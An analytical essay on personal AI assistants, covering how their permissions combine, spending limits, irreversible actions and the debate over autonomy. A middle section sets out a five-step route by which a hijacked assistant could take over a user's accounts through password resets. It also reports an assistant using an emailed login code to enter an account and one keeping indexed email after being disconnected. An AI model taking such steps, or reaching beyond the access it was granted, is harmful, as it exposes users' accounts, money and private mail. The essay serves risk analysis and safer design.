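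*AURA-Eval* (2026) rates the intensity of a harm separately from its scale, so leaked passwords have the same intensity whether one person or a thousand people receive them. It also distinguishes restoring a system from undoing the consequences. Nassi and colleagues rated the disruption from the open window as minor because the user can easily close it, but closing it would not recover a laptop stolen while it was open.

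### How access to email opens other accounts

Even a careful rating of each permission can miss what an assistant can do by combining them. When Mehdi Jamei used Instinct, the assistant took a login code from his email and used it to get into another account. Reading email and opening websites are ordinary permissions, but together they let an assistant pass a check meant to show that the account's owner is present.

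*Instinct’s AI Assistant Can Book the Table — and Keep the Inbox*, published by Captain Compliance, which sells privacy compliance services, points out that an assistant able to fetch a code from Gmail can also read everything else in the inbox. It could also use the inbox to reset passwords, so an outsider who hijacked an assistant with a browser and read-only access to email might be able to do the same.

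1. The assistant opens a shopping site, enters the user's email address and clicks "forgot password".
2. The site emails a reset link to the user.
3. The assistant reads the email and opens the link.
4. It sets a new password and logs in.
5. It can now order with the saved card, and the user's old password no longer works.

The user never connected the shopping account to her assistant, so it won't appear in her list of approved apps. But her assistant's real authority includes every account that can be reset through her inbox. Under the Gemini researchers' scheme, the theft of an account is a critical harm, even though she granted only read-only access to her email.

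Some accounts would remain inaccessible, such as those that also require a physical security key or a code from an app on a phone the assistant can't use. A maker can also block access through email, as Meta has tried to do by having Muse ignore login codes and reset links.

Checking combinations gets harder as a user grants more permissions. An assistant with *n* permissions has *n*(*n* − 1) ÷ 2 pairs of them, so four permissions make six pairs and ten make 45. Most pairs, such as calendar and lights, are harmless. But a user who adds a tenth permission would have to check it against the nine already granted, and few users will do this.

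Instinct's authority has grown quickly. Cadena 3's *Instinct, el asistente de IA viral, ahora cuenta con su propio correo* reports that the assistant now has its own email address and partnerships with Stripe and the password manager 1Password. The separate address could make some tasks safer. A user who wants to return a jumper can forward one receipt to Instinct instead of giving it access to her whole inbox, and when Instinct signs up for a new service, the password reset links can go to a mailbox that doesn't contain her private emails. The 1Password partnership makes Instinct riskier because it gives the assistant an easier way into her existing accounts.

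Withdrawing a permission may not undo its effects. One Instinct user said he received a summary of his emails a few hours after disconnecting his Google account, according to Libero Quotidiano's *Instinct, l'IA che ti fa da assistente personale*. The assistant confirmed that it had stored the messages as readable text for later searches. Instinct's terms allow the company to keep using data it has already indexed, so a hijacker might still find a bank letter in the stored data after the assistant has lost access to the inbox.

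A user can limit these combinations by splitting tasks between assistants. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's technology and media regulator, advises organisations to create several OpenClaw assistants with narrow roles rather than one "all-powerful" assistant. This works only if the assistants can't pass information to one another. Shane Mac's two Grok Bots had separate roles, but his bank balances still reached his colleagues.

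### A $50 limit and a $20,000 transfer

Broader control doesn't always mean a larger possible loss. One assistant might shop, send email and control the lights, but be unable to spend more than $50 on any purchase. Another might only make bank transfers, of up to $20,000. The figures below are illustrative and assume that both get 1 per cent of their payments wrong.

| | Broad assistant | Narrow assistant |
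|---|---|---|
| Largest single payment | $50 | $20,000 |
| Payments a year | 120 | 12 |
| Wrong payments a year, on average | 1.2 | 0.12 |
| Average yearly loss, at most | $60 | $2,400 |

The broad assistant makes ten times as many wrong payments but loses one-fortieth as much money. To lose as little, the narrow assistant would have to get only one transfer in 4,000 wrong. The real difference in losses could be larger, because money is usually easier to recover from a card purchase than from a bank transfer.

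Once the comparison includes harms other than financial loss, both assistants could cause critical harm under the Gemini researchers' scheme, the narrow one by losing more than $10,000 and the broad one by leaking email. A spending limit would not stop the leak, so a user who wants the broad assistant also needs limits on where it can send information and whom it can contact.

The $50 limit is also weaker than it looks if it applies to each purchase instead of the total. A hijacked assistant could spend $20,000 in 400 purchases, and at one a minute that would take less than seven hours. The total loss from a repeated error is

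loss = the smaller of *L* and *r* × *t* × *c*

where *r* is the number of wrong purchases an hour, *t* is the number of hours before somebody stops them, *c* is the cost of each and *L* is the limit on total spending. If an assistant wrongly spends $15 every ten minutes, a user who notices after an hour loses $90. If she is asleep for eight hours, she loses $720. A limit of $50 a day would keep the loss to $50 in either case.

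Programmers are already letting their assistants work for longer without stopping. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code typically worked for about 45 seconds before stopping, but the cut-off for the longest 0.1 per cent of these runs rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. New users let it act without asking for approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and people who had used it 750 times did so in more than 40 per cent. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, so many were probably still watching, which people can't do when an assistant shops while they sleep.

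Irreversible actions need a different kind of limit, because noticing them quickly doesn't help. In Anthropic's sample of 998,481 actions, 0.8 per cent appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an assistant that takes 40 actions a day would do something irreversible about every three days. Nearly half the sample was programming work, so a personal assistant that mostly writes to people would probably do so more often.

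*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that monitoring and undo buttons are never enough when a harm is both irreversible and too large to accept. The designer then has to withhold the permission or send the action through a separate system with its own authorisation. For the $20,000 transfer, that could mean letting the assistant fill in the details but requiring the customer to release the money herself in her bank's own app.

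A harm that is small for each user can still be large in total if one flaw affects many people. Muse had about 2.8 million installations within 12 days of its launch, according to the research firm Apptopia, as reported in the Israeli newspaper Globes. If a flaw cost 1 per cent of those users $50 each, the total would be $1.4 million, the same as 70 mistaken transfers of $20,000 each. Meta and the card companies would have to deal with 28,000 refunds, even though each user would consider the problem minor.

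### Mitchell's argument about autonomy

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known case that risk rises as people give up control. It divides systems into five levels. At the first, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, the model chooses between paths, and at the third, it picks tools. At the fourth, it decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the fifth, it writes and runs new code. Most personal assistants are at the fourth level, though OpenClaw's ability to run commands brings it close to the fifth.

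The researchers reviewed products and earlier studies, then considered how greater autonomy would affect 14 values, including privacy, safety and accuracy. They expect more harm for three main reasons. An early mistake can spread through later steps with no person to catch it. Actions that are safe individually can combine in harmful ways. And an assistant with wider access gives an attacker more to exploit. For example, they say an assistant given access to a bank account for shopping could also drain the account. In 2025, they noted that this concern had led companies to hold back assistants that buy things on their own. By late 2026, Grok Bot could charge a saved card without asking each time.

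The paper opposes only full autonomy, a narrower conclusion than its most quoted sentence, which says that more risks arise as a user cedes more control. It argues that systems with some human control offer a better balance of risk and benefit. It also acknowledges that at the first four levels of autonomy, developers control what code the system can use and can therefore block it from contacting outsiders.

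Critics can accept all of this and still argue that limits and reversibility matter more than breadth of control. Programmers let OpenAI's Codex CLI run in "full-auto" mode because it works inside a sandbox, a closed environment that limits the damage it can do, according to *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026). By the same principle, a personal assistant could reorder groceries all year on a card that holds $50. But tighter limits also make the assistant less useful, and a sandbox can't contain a private email once a friend has received it.

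*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) adds that developers can choose how much autonomy to allow, whatever the assistant's abilities. A very capable assistant has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. But low autonomy doesn't guarantee safety. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that harmful users can exploit a system that does little by itself. For example, a former partner might approve every command the assistant sends to his victim's thermostat.

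The disagreement is partly about whether autonomy makes harm more severe or more likely. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) claims that autonomy "multiplies the consequence" of any single misuse or malfunction. IMDA instead lists autonomy among the factors that affect how likely harm is, and lists reversibility and the range of possible actions among those that affect how severe it is. If IMDA is right, a $50 spending limit keeps the worst loss at $50 however independently the assistant works.

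Whether autonomy makes an error more severe depends on the error. A single wrong transfer loses the same amount whether or not anyone was supervising the assistant, although supervision might have prevented it. But a repeated mistake does more damage the longer the assistant works alone, until it reaches a limit. Autonomy therefore increases severity mainly where nobody has limited the total, and people rarely limit how many messages an assistant can send.

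Anthropic's data offer some evidence that risk and autonomy can differ. Claude rated groups of similar actions from 1 to 10 on each.

| Type of action | Autonomy | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 7.7 | 2.2 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 7.6 | 1.7 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| Moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 2.9 | 4.8 |

The laboratory work had the lowest autonomy of the four and the highest risk, because of what the system was handling. But these ratings are Claude's estimates of possible harm, not records of actual harm. Anthropic also couldn't tell whether the trades were real, and a risk rating of 2.2 seems low for automated trading in a currency with irreversible payments. People may give systems more freedom in tasks they already consider safe, which would make autonomy look less dangerous than it is.

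Anthropic found that people were involved in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 per cent on complex ones. This is one pattern that supports Mitchell and colleagues, because oversight was weaker where mistakes are harder to predict.

### Incident data that would decide the question

To find out whether breadth or limits matter more, researchers would need to know what each assistant was allowed to do at the time of the incident. A useful incident report would list the assistant's permissions and spending limits, the action it took, the loss, how long the problem went unnoticed, whether anyone reversed it, and how many other users had the same problem.

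Researchers would also need figures on ordinary use, which are hard to get. Instinct's founder says its customers' transactions are worth nearly $1 billion a year, but Libero Quotidiano notes that the company hasn't published its number of users or explained how it calculates the figure.

Public records of tools can fill a small part of the gap. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) tracked 177,436 tools made for assistants between November 2024 and February 2026. Tools that take actions grew from 27 to 65 per cent of use over that period. Stein suggests that regulators could monitor tools for financial transactions in the same way, which would show how many assistants could move money but would not measure losses.

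Comparing users who grant many permissions with users who grant few could mislead, because people who grant more probably also give their assistants more work. They would have more accidents even if each action were equally safe. A company introducing a new connection, such as access to a password manager, could avoid this problem by giving it immediately to a random half of the users who ask for it and making the rest wait. Both groups would keep the same spending limits. More severe harm in the first group would be good evidence that broader access is itself dangerous. The company could then run a second trial that varied only the spending limits.

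Severe harm is probably rare, so these trials would have to be very large. Suppose one user in 100,000 suffered severe harm each year and the new connection doubled that rate. With two million users in each group, there would be about 20 cases in a year among users without the connection and 40 among those with it. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about one time in 100. With 200,000 users in each group, the expected result would be two cases against four, a difference that chance could easily produce.
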